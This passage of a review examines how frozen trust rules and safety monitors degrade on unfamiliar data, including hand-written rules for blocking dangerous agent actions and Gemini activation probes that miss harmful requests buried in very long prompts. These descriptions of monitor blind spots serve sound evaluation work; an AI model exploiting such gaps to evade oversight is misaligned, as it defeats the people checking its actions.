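| Test set | Actions | Exact verdict right | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions flagged |
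|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | 300 | 94.7% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Familiar types of action | 630 | 95.4% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Outside corpus | 189 | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |

The published rates imply that the outside corpus contains 87 actions to block and 58 to allow. A rule that blocked everything would be 46% accurate on that corpus, and the hand-written rules beat it by 2 points. They beat it by 41 points on the 630 familiar actions, 344 of which should be blocked. Yang scored those 630 actions with an already patched version of the rules, so the 95% may be somewhat too high.

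The outside corpus is also harder. In 98 of its 189 actions, the verdict depends on intent. An engineer fixing a fault and an intruder stealing a password can use the same command to read the stored password, and a rule that receives only the text must give both the same verdict. Yang also asked language models to judge the actions. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.0% on the familiar actions to 85.2% on the outside corpus, while GPT-5.5 rose from 76.2% to 83.6%. So the outside actions were not much harder for a judge that can consider meaning, although a weaker model, DeepSeek, fell by 17 points.

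Yang then wrote extra rules using separate examples from outside sources, which raised accuracy on the outside corpus from 48% to 56%. Yang concludes that no amount of rule-writing can deal with threats that depend on intent. The results by category only partly support this. Of the five categories Yang classes as intent-dependent, three did not improve, but the other two rose by 12 and 13 points. In the category whose dangers have fixed, recognisable wording, the enlarged set of rules was still only 77% accurate. Some of the fall in accuracy must therefore have come from ordinary gaps in the rules.

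Yang is the only author and tested the rules on curated collections. An independent annotator relabelled the outside corpus and mostly agreed with the original labels, which gives them some support. But the size of the drop depends heavily on how many lookalike actions the corpus contains. Real agents probably take far more harmless, routine actions, so neither 95% nor 48% is a reliable estimate for live use.

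### Rules learned from driving conditions

The driving monitor of Salvi and colleagues, a trust rule for a car's perception system, learns its rules from data but keeps them readable. Each training case combines a label for whether perception made a mistake, such as missing an object ahead, with a description of the conditions, for example the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the contrast of the image. The algorithm sorts the cases into groups:

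1. It takes the next case and looks for an existing group with similar conditions. The average member of a group is its *prototype*.
2. If a group is close enough, the case joins it and slightly changes its prototype and its rule. Otherwise the case starts a new group.
3. From time to time, the algorithm merges or removes groups that add little to the predictions.

Each group produces one rule of the form "IF the conditions resemble this prototype, THEN expect a mistake" or "THEN expect no mistake". In one example, the prototype is a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67, and the rule predicts no mistake. An engineer can also add a prototype by hand before training starts.

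Resemblance is a matter of degree. If o is the list of current conditions, p the prototype and σ the spread of the group, then

membership = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²).

Membership is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of σ, and it never reaches zero. A monitor trained only on dry roads can therefore still produce an output for snow, based on the nearest groups, even if they are far away.

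The groups also show where perception is reliable. If perception was wrong on 2% of the 400 images in a group, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. This assumes the images are independent, but consecutive frames from one drive are correlated, so the true margin would be wider.

On the driving data that Salvi and colleagues evaluated, their monitor improved safety more than competing monitors did, while still letting the car carry out its task. That result ranks the monitors on one dataset, but it doesn't estimate how much accuracy the rules would lose in conditions missing from training. The running accuracy from test-then-train doesn't estimate that loss either if most new cases resemble recent ones. A direct test would leave every snowy drive, or every drive in one city, out of training and compare the monitor's accuracy on those drives with its accuracy on familiar ones.

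### Guarantees on slightly different items

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested one of the simplest trust rules, a confidence threshold meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy among trusted answers. The monitored systems choose which of five purposes a request to a voice assistant has. They are Jev, a commercial model, and Laya, an open model that Brom and Weigang also trained further on Portuguese requests.

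In one test, researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 requests from a set of 2,000, chose a threshold on each draw and checked it on the full set. When they chose a threshold whose measured accuracy just reached the target, its accuracy on the full set fell below the target in 39% to 53% of draws, wherever the target was demanding enough to matter. A rate near half is expected, because about half of such estimates will be too high. Thresholds chosen with Learn then Test fell below the target in at most 3.2% of draws, within the 5% that the method allows.

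Brom and Weigang then applied thresholds chosen this way to about 3,000 other requests in each of two languages, from the same public collection. The guarantee still held in four of six cases. In the fifth, the further-trained Laya was 97.5% accurate on the original requests and 96.5% on the new ones. This one-point drop was enough to make a 99% guarantee fail in 30% of draws, even with Learn then Test. Near duplicates in the collection may have made the original requests a little too easy. In the last case, an English version of Laya lost no accuracy, but its confidence scores ranked the new requests differently, and a 95% guarantee failed in 6.1% of draws.

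A one-point loss of accuracy matters so much because a threshold set to release as many answers as possible leaves their accuracy barely above the target. Brom and Weigang call this margin the *slack*. With a target of 95%, Jev's trusted answers in English were 96.2% accurate, so the slack was 1.2 points. Brom and Weigang then applied the English threshold to the same requests in 51 other language versions. The trusted answers met the target in the 8 versions where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and missed it in the 43 where it lost 1.2 or more. Jev's confidence scores stayed well calibrated in all 51, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

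Typing errors can also push accuracy below the promised level. Brom and Weigang added typos to a tenth of the words and removed accents and punctuation, which lowered the further-trained Laya's accuracy in Portuguese from 97.3% to 93.9%. Its 95% promise had held in every draw on clean text but failed in every draw on the altered text. Jev lost only about one point in Portuguese, and its promise failed in 15% of draws. Training Laya on untidy text recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without lowering accuracy on clean text.

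New labels can restore a promised level, but they usually reduce coverage. With a threshold chosen on English requests, the released version of Laya reached the promised 95% in only one other language, Japanese. When Brom and Weigang used Learn then Test to choose a threshold in each language, it reached 95% in 35 of the 51 languages, but the median coverage was 4.5%.

Testing on held-out data from the same source can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Laya learned to tell real from fake Portuguese news articles with 98% accuracy, but removing only the punctuation cut its accuracy by 34 percentage points. Fake articles in both the training and held-out data contained more quotation marks and exclamation marks than real ones. Laya is an ordinary predictive model in this test, but a trust rule could depend on a similar accidental pattern, as the invoice rule did when it flagged a supplier by name.

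### Inputs of a new length

Kramár and colleagues built *probes*, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activations, to detect cyberattack requests to Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Every test set differs by design from both the training and validation data. For example, the short everyday prompts are all about coding in the test set but never in the validation set. The biggest difference is length, since most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but some test prompts run to about a million tokens.

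| Probe | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed | False alarms on long everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

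Most of the loss comes from averaging. A linear probe scores each token and takes the mean, so a harmful sentence hardly changes the result when a million tokens of ordinary code surround it. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

The successful redesign computes the weighted average within windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest window. It was trained on the same short prompts, but the miss rate on long prompts fell from 88% to 3%. However, it raises more false alarms, because a longer prompt has more windows and one of them is more likely to score high by chance. Using only the highest-scoring tokens raises even more, flagging 7.8% of long everyday prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

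An overall score would have hidden the failure. Kramár and colleagues summarise each probe with a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on an everyday prompt ten times as much as a missed harmful request. The attention probe scored only slightly worse than the windowed one (3.5% against 2.6%), even though it missed seven in eight of the long harmful requests.

The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data, but this lowered the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

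The researchers made the long prompts artificially, by surrounding short requests with public code. They also designed the windows to handle long prompts, so the 3% miss rate can't be used to predict the miss rate on a kind of input that nobody anticipated.

### Changes inside the monitored system

An update to the monitored system can change the internal numbers that a rule uses as input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this could harm a safety classifier that detects toxic comments. They represented each comment by its *embedding*, the list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and trained the classifier, a logistic regression, on 7,000 embeddings. They froze the classifier and simulated an update by adding random changes to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments, without updating any language model.

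The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its mistakes, its confidence was above 0.8. A company that monitored average confidence might have concluded that the classifier still worked.

Confidence stays high because logistic regression bases it on how far the sum of the weighted inputs is from zero, in either direction. If noise moves the sum from +3 to −2, the prediction flips from toxic to safe, but the confidence only drops from 95% to 88%.

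It is unclear how closely this noise resembles real updates, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real drift as unknown. They describe the change as a turn of about 1° in the direction of the embedding. By their formula, though, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. This gives it a typical length of 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which would turn the embedding by about 31°. Another of their simulations adds the same small vector to every embedding. This should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged, yet they report that it collapses. The experiment illustrates well how a classifier can fail while its confidence stays high, but it can't be used to estimate the damage from a real update.

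### How the gaps compare

The studies use different scores, so their gaps can't be compared on one scale. We can still ask how much of each rule's benefit remained on unfamiliar cases.

| Rule | What changed | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's fitted confidence threshold | Families of question | Cut errors among returned answers from about a third to zero | Cut them from 37% to 35% |
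| Yang's hand-written rules | Source and mix of actions | 41 points more accurate than blocking everything | 2 points more accurate |
| Learn then Test threshold of Brom and Weigang | Other items from the same collection | Broke a 99% promise in 2% of draws | Broke it in 30% |
| Attention probe of Kramár and colleagues | Length of input | Caught 90% of harmful requests | Caught 12% |
| Toxicity classifier of Sahoo and colleagues | Simulated noise in embeddings | AUROC of about 0.85 | AUROC of 0.50 |

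In four of the five rows, the rules lost almost all of their benefit. The invoice rule lost only 6 points, but most of its later invoices are the same kind as before. The researchers chose changes that would strain the rules, and papers are also easier to publish when they report a failure, so these figures are better read as examples of what can happen than as typical losses.

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much performance will be lost. Long prompts made one probe nearly useless but did not harm another trained on the same short prompts. A guarantee failed on new items that few people could have told apart from the old ones. Whether a rule still works well enough depends on whether the change affects something the rule relies on, and on how much worse its result could get before becoming unacceptable. The invoice company could accept 10% error among trusted outputs,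 but it can leave itself more room by setting its threshold for 7%, which means trusting fewer values.

### Whether simple or hand-written rules carry over better

Lee's results are the best evidence for hand-written rules. The hand-weighted formula ranked the test answers better than the fitted model did, but there were only 37 answers. Lee's fixed rules also handled all 8 test questions about database columns that had changed, while the four comparison models handled none. The rules use the database's current list of columns, so their output changes when a column disappears. The comparison models had less information, which exaggerates the difference.

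Yang's results suggest the opposite. The hand-written rules lost 47 points on the outside corpus, while the strongest language-model judge lost about 6. Yang also tried a simple learned rule that gives each new action the verdict of the most similar past one. On actions whose danger depends on intent, it was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. In the Gemini tests, the simplest probe did worst on long prompts. The toxicity classifier whose performance collapsed under simulated noise was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned classifier.

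Simpler rules give a search fewer chances to fit coincidences, so they should shrink the same-period gap, but simplicity does not make a pattern hold in new settings. A confidence threshold has only one number to set, which leaves very little to overfit, yet a one-point change in the monitored system's accuracy was enough to invalidate its guarantee. The rule conditions that carried over best in these tests were more closely tied to the cause of the errors, such as a check of which columns currently exist or a window about as long as a suspicious phrase.

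Few of the comparisons are fair tests of simplicity, because the simple and complex rules usually had different information. The Gemini probes, however, all used activations from the same model. A linear probe that used the highest recent average, instead of the average over the whole prompt, missed 1.7% of long harmful requests but raised false alarms on 13.6% of long everyday prompts. So the way a probe combined its scores mattered more than how complex it was. To find out which kind of rule suits its data, a company can freeze a simple rule and a complex one with the same inputs and run both on the same unfamiliar cases.

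### Why these tests cannot measure the speed of decline

A controlled test compares a rule's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't measure when unfamiliar cases will arrive or how many there will be. Suppose the invoice rule is 86% accurate on familiar invoices and 50% accurate on a new type. If the new type makes up a share u of all invoices, overall accuracy is 86 − 36u percent, which falls to 80% when u is one sixth. That could happen within a month if the company takes on a large new supplier, or never if the new type stays rare.

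The invoice company can measure the 36 points in an afternoon with a few hundred audited examples. To measure how u changes from month to month, it needs a dated record, which may show that the invoices changed in some way the test did not include. A controlled test also cannot show whether a loss is permanent. A rule's performance can recover when a seasonal supplier leaves or drop suddenly after an update, and the company can distinguish these cases only by measuring the same frozen rule repeatedly.

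## Studies that follow frozen rules and models through time

Few researchers have measured a frozen trust rule month after month. Most studies that follow a frozen rule or model over time test an ordinary predictive model, such as one that forecasts hospital admissions. Their results apply only partly to trust rules, but they show how a score can keep some useful properties while losing others.

### A trust signal on Telegram and Reddit

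In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) come closest to testing a trust rule. They froze two text classifiers and compared the classifiers' errors in later periods with a trust signal that requires no labels. One classifier was trained on 4,000 messages sent in January 2026 to predict which messages from eleven war-reporting Telegram channels would be forwarded heavily. The other was trained on 4,000 Reddit posts from 2019 to predict which posts about climate would attract the most votes. Both are ordinary predictive models that serve as the monitored system.

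The signal is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer, so an answer with 80% confidence scores 0.20. Averaged over a period, it equals the error rate that the classifier would have if its probabilities were accurate. (The main text of the paper describes a combination of three measures, but the table of results names only this one.)

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
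|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, January to May 2026: signal | 21.2% | 23.2% | 24.7% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Telegram: true error | 13.4% | 24.0% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Reddit, 2019 to 2023: signal | 24.1% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Reddit: true error | 15.3% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 33.9% | 34.5% |

The signal ranked the periods roughly in order of their true error, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit (1 means an identical order). This is weak evidence because with only five periods, a random order would score at least 0.60 about one time in six and at least 0.90 about one time in 24.

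A rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes. The true error rose by 21 points on Telegram and 19 on Reddit, but the signal rose by only 3 points on each. Someone who read the signal as an error rate would have expected about one in four answers on Telegram in May to be wrong, but more than one in three were. An alarm set to go off when the signal rose by a fifth would never have gone off on either platform.

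Confident mistakes explain part of the difference. Between January and May, the share of Telegram messages that the classifier got wrong with high confidence rose from 1.7% to 10.3%. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds only 0.05 to the total used to compute the average, the same amount as a right answer at that confidence.

Multiplying the signal by a fixed correction factor would not have solved the problem. By March, error had risen four points for every point the signal had gained since January. By May the ratio was seven to one, because the signal had slipped back slightly while error kept rising. Shakhovska and colleagues also measured how easily a separate classifier could tell new messages from January's. That measure also peaked in March, so it was no better at tracking the later rise in error.

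Ageing may not explain all of the first jump in error. A classifier trained on only 300 January messages was 1.3 points more accurate in January than in February, while one trained on 4,000 was 10.4 points more accurate. This could happen if some January test messages were also in the training data, and the paper does not say that they were kept apart. It is therefore safer to measure from February, and from then until May the true error still rose by 10.6 points while the signal rose by 1 point.

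The decline occurred in more than one kind of classifier. A small language model that Shakhovska and colleagues trained for the Telegram task fell from 70% accuracy in January to 59% five months later.

They also used their signal as a trust rule, accepting the classifier's output only for the messages with the lowest estimated risk. Across the later Telegram periods, the classifier was wrong on 29.2% of all messages, but the error rate among trusted outputs was 22.8% at 70% coverage and 18.9% at 50% coverage. On Reddit, the error rate was 32.4% on all messages, 26.9% at 70% coverage and 23.4% at 50% coverage. The signal was still useful for choosing which outputs to trust, even though it was a poor guide to the overall error rate.

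Fixing the coverage lets the threshold move with the new data, so this was not quite a test of a frozen rule. With a frozen threshold, coverage would have varied from month to month. The results also combine all the later periods, so they cannot show whether the rule was less useful in May than in February.

### Unchanged models after 34 months underground

In their study of phones in mines, Platte and colleagues tested ordinary predictive models over a longer interval. The models use magnetic readings to predict which stretch of tunnel a person is in and which direction they are walking. Nearly three years after collecting the training data, the researchers walked part of one mine again and ran the unchanged models on the new readings.

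The score is precision, the share of predictions for a place that are right, averaged over all places. In the original tests, precision was higher on a random split than on a new phone by a median of 0.14, and higher than on a new person by 0.41. These gaps come from 112 sets of matched models and measure the effect of changing the phone or person within the original recordings, not the effect of time.

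For the best type of input, median precision on a new person had been 65.6% in the original test. At first sight it was 18.7% in the retest, a loss of 47 points. Platte and colleagues divided that loss into three parts:

| Score | Median precision | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retest, all 95 original places and directions | 18.7% | |
| Retest, only the 42 that people could still reach | 42.2% | 23.5 points |
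| Retest, also accepting a neighbouring stretch | 63.6% | 21.4 points |
| Original test | 65.6% | 2.1 points |

The first 23.5 points are unrelated to the models. Much of the mine was closed to the researchers, and any place they couldn't visit scored zero. The next 21.4 points may reflect uncertain boundaries, since the original markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. That leaves 2.1 points for real change in the magnetic readings.

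The last figure is too optimistic because accepting neighbouring stretches makes any model look better, and random guessing would have produced about half of the gain. Platte and colleagues therefore treat 23.4 points, the difference between 42.2% and 65.6%, as the upper limit on real change. Even that difference includes the effect of a newer phone. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it kept averaging accuracy over suppliers that no longer send invoices.

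Dropping the closed places from the score can hide how often a model still predicts them. One group of models had a precision of 35.5% on the 42 reachable places, slightly above the 34% of two similar groups. But 41% of its predictions were for places no longer in the test, compared with 10% to 12% for the other two. When categories disappear from the data, a trust rule that sorts outputs into categories needs a similar check of how often it still assigns outputs to the missing ones.

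The study also shows that a method's average can be misleading. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times with the same settings and data. Its mean precision was 32.5%, compared with about 1% for chance, so it easily passed a test of whether the mean was better than chance. But 34 of the 77 models had collapsed during training and predicted the same place every time. The researchers' own criterion uses the fifth percentile of repeated runs, which for this configuration was far below chance. In the retest, the same 43 of the 77 models still beat chance.

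A company would notice a collapsed model if it tested that particular model before using it. The risk is greater when software refits a model automatically and the company relies on the average from earlier runs. Most configurations in the study were much steadier. In the best-documented one, about 95% of the 299 runs had a precision of at least 39% after 34 months.

### Thresholds can fail before rankings do

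Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware detector on three months of a timestamped collection and tested it on the next eleven. The detector is a set of decision trees that scores programs by how likely they are to be malicious, so it is closer to a safety classifier than to a trust rule.

The malware classifier still ranked malicious programs above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC that never fell below 0.9986. Its threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

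Both results can be true because AUROC averages over all pairs of programs, while this threshold depends on the few harmless programs with the highest scores. An increase from 0.1% to 0.62% means another 0.52% of harmless programs crossed the threshold. Even if each had moved from below every malicious program to above every malicious program, AUROC would have fallen by only 0.0052. If all scores rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but false alarms could increase until every harmless program was flagged.

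The detector also had trouble with new kinds of malware. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these families, compared with 97% to 99% from familiar ones. With monthly retraining, it caught 96% to 99.5% of malware overall.

A similar split appeared in a much longer study of hospital admissions. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary predictive model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Western Australia. They then replayed the records of 455,496 later visits, quarter by quarter, through the end of 2023.

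| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023, average |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Average daily error in beds needed | 0.035 | 7.42 |

*Calibration error* is the typical difference between the predicted risk and the share of patients who are actually admitted. The model's predictions of which patients would need a bed improved slightly, but its predictions of how many beds the hospital would need got worse. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day in the later period, so an error of 7.4 beds is about 3.6 percentage points of risk per patient. An error of that size hardly matters for any one patient, but the errors add up when staff use the total to plan a ward.

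The near-zero bed error for 2016–2017 must be an average in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, because chance alone would move a daily total by several beds. The larger error in later years therefore probably means that forecasts were mostly too high or mostly too low for months at a time. Performance was worst in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19, rather than declining steadily. Retraining every three or six months reduced the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, although the retrained models' error also grew over the six years.

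Calibration can also fail when nothing obvious has changed. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied an unchanged model to 152 later patients whose measured characteristics did not differ significantly from those of earlier ones. AUROC was still 0.88, but the model overestimated risk and its *calibration slope* was 0.58. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Overfitting also lowers the slope, so some of this miscalibration may have been present in new patients from the original period too.

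These results matter because trust rules usually rely on a threshold. Suppose the invoice company monitors only the AUROC of its rule's score. If the scores of wrong and right outputs rise together, AUROC will stay the same while more wrong values pass the threshold and go to payment. As long as the ranking holds, the company can fix this fairly easily by keeping the rule's conditions and using recent audits to set a new threshold.

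Some thresholds hold up better on later data. *Risk-Informed Complaint Management in Neurosurgery* tested an ordinary predictive model of which complaints will escalate into disputes. It set the model's threshold on complaints from 2016 to 2022, then applied it to complaints from 2023 to 2025. On the later data, the model caught 59% of the complaints that escalated and wrongly flagged 23% of the rest. With a slightly different threshold fitted to the whole record, the figures were 63% and 21%, but this comparison is rough because the whole record includes the later years.

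The model has only four yes/no inputs, so it produced 15 different probabilities on the later data. Lowering the chosen threshold of 0.209 to as low as 0.15 would not have changed any verdicts, because no complaint scored in that range. With a continuous score, by contrast, small shifts can move many cases across a threshold. The malware threshold was also harder to maintain because it allowed very few false alarms. Raising the false alarm rate by half a percentage point would hardly matter for the complaint model, but it multiplied the malware detector's false alarms by six.

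### Clinical models that held steady

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of clinical AI after development. Its search found 1,214 records, but only 18 studies qualified, and few of those followed a system in live use. In one of the 18, calibration worsened while ranking stayed relatively stable, as in the admissions model. Another is the clearest case of a live model whose performance stayed steady.

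Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed an ordinary predictive model at Amsterdam's university hospitals. The model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that doctors can avoid testing patients at low risk. It ran in the live record system from October 2021 to September 2022, but doctors could not see its predictions.

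Conditions changed considerably during the year. The training data included no COVID-19 patients, but 328 of the 3,035 visits involved the disease. Treatment rules changed from month to month, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell. Average AUROC was still 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests.

Schinkel and colleagues put the monthly scores on control charts, which mark a month as unusual if its score falls outside the range expected from ordinary variation. No month was marked as unusual, although AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. The average error of the predicted probabilities also stayed within its control limits. With about 250 visits and 34 positive tests a month, chance alone makes a monthly AUROC uncertain by about 0.10 either way. The monthly scores are therefore consistent with a steady model, but a fall of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed in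 any single month. The yearly average is better evidence that the ranking held, because it is uncertain by only about 0.03. None of the reported scores tests a fixed threshold.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. Because every model was tested on the same patients, an unusually difficult test year could not make the older models look worse than the newer ones. For predicting deaths, AUROC was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data, 0.878 for the 2017 model, and highest, at 0.881, for the 2013 model. Using ten-year-old data therefore lowered AUROC by less than 0.03, though AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

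Some large drops in performance happen when a model moves to a new setting and have little to do with time. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe a COVID-19 diagnosis model with an AUROC above 0.95 on public datasets. Over 19 weeks of use at several hospitals, its AUROC was about 0.70, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. A chart starting on the first day of use would have shown fairly steady performance, but not the drop of about 0.25 from the public datasets.

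Separating such losses from ageing requires a held-out score from the training period, which *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* reports. Its model predicts which cancer patients feel very uncertain about their illness. AUROC was 0.763 on the training data, 0.724 on other patients from the same period and 0.663 on later patients at the same hospital. It therefore fell by 0.039 within the training period and by another 0.061 on later patients, similar to the invoice rule's losses of 5 and 6 points. The model also underestimated risk for later patients at low to moderate risk.

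### Earlier studies of ageing

Three older studies did much to make tests split by date common. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that published scores for Android malware classifiers were high partly because the tests were unrealistic. Some experiments trained classifiers on newer apps than they tested them on, or used a much larger share of malware than phones encounter. *TESSERACT* set rules for avoiding both problems and proposed a single score that averages performance over time. This score makes detectors easy to compare, but unlike Canale's experiment, it cannot show whether a poor month came from the ranking or from the threshold.

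*WILDS* (2021) collected ten datasets with natural changes between places, devices or periods. As Platte and colleagues note, it showed that tests on familiar data overstate performance after such changes. Shakhovska and colleagues object that such benchmarks cover one type of change at a time, while in practice several happen together. In the mine retest, for example, the phone and the person were both new, and 34 months had passed between recordings. This makes the retest more realistic, but it also means that the loss cannot be attributed to any one change.

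Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, followed four standard types of predictive model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They found that performance degraded with age in 91% of cases. That figure applies to their particular models, datasets and measures of error, though people often cite it as the chance that any AI system will decline. The choice of measure matters, since the admissions model aged well for six years by AUROC but badly by bed error. None of these three studies tested trust rules, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many trust rules will fail.

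### What replaying a record can and cannot show

All the studies above replay stored data, except those of live systems. Replay is quick, needs few resources, and lets researchers run several frozen models on the same months. It can reveal a gap between earlier and later performance, show whether a decline was sudden or gradual, and test whether an old threshold still meets its original target. The invoice company could apply last year's rule to every audited output since then in an afternoon.

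The choice of data limits how far the results apply. Shakhovska and colleagues dropped the middle third of messages by forwarding rate, leaving only the clearly popular and clearly unpopular ones. A classifier in use would also have to classify the messages in between, and this experiment doesn't show how its errors on those would change. Public collections with dated records are also scarce, and people are more likely to replay a record already known to contain an interesting change.

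Stored labels can be better than those available at the time. A Telegram message keeps gathering views and forwards after its first day, and security companies sometimes change their verdict on a program months later. As with late labels, a rule should be learned only from what was known at its cut-off, so the invoice company should keep the date of every correction to an audit. The final labels are still the best for scoring the test, as long as the definition of a correct output has not changed.

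Live data also arrive incomplete. The blood-culture model made no prediction until at least 20% of the vital signs and 20% of the laboratory results it needed were in the system, and then updated its prediction every 20 minutes. A replay of finished records could easily include results that arrived too late for a real decision. Running a model live with its outputs hidden, as Schinkel and colleagues did, tests it on data as they actually arrive. El Arab and colleagues describe another model whose performance deteriorated markedly in its first hidden run, before any doctor had used it.

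Neither replay nor a hidden run can show how people will react to a model's predictions. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department*, an earlier evaluation of the Amsterdam model, predicted that the share of positive cultures would change once doctors could see the predictions, because they might use the model on a broader group of patients. A year of stable hidden predictions doesn't rule out such a change. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* sets out the next step for the model, a randomised trial.

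The invoice company could follow the same order on a smaller scale. After replaying months 10 to 12, it would run the frozen rule silently for a month, recording each verdict before the auditors begin their checks. It could then show the flags for a random half of incoming invoices and hide them for the other half. The rule, the invoice reader and the month would be the same for both halves, so if error among trusted outputs differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from how people responded to the flags. For a fair comparison, auditors would have to check random samples from both halves without knowing which outputs the rule had flagged.

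## Checking a rule in live use when outcomes are late or missing

A replay uses a finished record, in which auditors have already settled which outputs were right. In live use, the company has to judge the rule before that record is complete, and some outcomes will never be recorded. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the true answer may be missing for any predictive model. There may be too few experts to label the cases. The outcome may be impossible to observe, such as how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Or the outcome may take years to appear, as when a court wants to know whether somebody reoffends.

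A trust rule can itself cause outcomes to go missing. When the invoice rule flags a value, a clerk looks at the invoice and types in the right amount. If the software saves only the clerk's amount, nobody can find out later whether the AI system's value was wrong. Unflagged values go to payment unchanged, so mistakes in them can still be discovered. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because they are recorded for only some outputs, depending on which ones the rule flags.

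### How released outputs hide false alarms

Suppose the invoice reader produces 3,000 values a month, and the rule performs as it did on the 300 held-back outputs. The company then buys a scanner that makes slightly softer images. The invoice reader is as accurate as before, but the rule now classifies many more scans as blurred.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Right and trusted | 1,980 | 1,710 |
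| Wrong and trusted | 150 | 120 |
| Right and flagged | 270 | 540 |
| Wrong and flagged | 600 | 630 |
| Error among trusted outputs | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| False alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
| Accuracy of the rule | 86% | 78% |

The rule's false alarm rate has doubled, so clerks check 270 more correct values a month, and the rule is only 3 points more accurate than trusting everything. But even if suppliers and accountants eventually report every wrong payment, the company learns only about released values, and on that evidence the rule appears to have improved slightly.

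The company can see without labels that coverage has dropped from 71% to 61%, but it can't tell from the drop alone which flags are needless.

### Auditing a random share of both groups

The easiest improvement is to save the AI system's original value next to the clerk's. Where the two differ, the flag was probably justified. But a clerk who sees a suggested amount may accept it too easily, and these comparisons cover only flagged values.

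A random audit of both trusted and flagged outputs can estimate all four counts in the table. The auditor judges the value the AI system originally produced, without knowing whether it was trusted or flagged. The company's 200 random audits a month already work this way, provided the software keeps the original values.

The two groups don't need the same audit rate. Undetected mistakes among trusted values cost money, so the company might audit one in ten of those and only one in thirty of the flagged values. It then gives each audited output a weight of 1/π, where π is the output's chance of selection. A trusted output counts as 10 and a flagged one as 30. If the sample happened to match the new scanner's month exactly, the audit would give:

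| | Audited | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and trusted | 171 | 10 | 1,710 |
| Wrong and trusted | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Right and flagged | 18 | 30 | 540 |
| Wrong and flagged | 21 | 30 | 630 |

The weighted totals reproduce the true false alarm rate of 24% and the true accuracy of 78%. Without the weights, the company would calculate an accuracy of 192 / 222, or 86%, and conclude that nothing had changed. It would also calculate a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

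A real sample would differ from this one by chance. The estimate of 24% has a standard error of about 3 points, mostly because it depends on 18 false alarms that each stand for 30. That is precise enough to distinguish 24% from 12% within a month.

The weights work only if every output has some chance of selection and the company knows that chance. If it never audits flagged values, no weighting can make up for the missing labels. An auditor who replaces an illegible invoice with an easier one also makes the weights wrong, because the real chances of selection no longer match the recorded ones.

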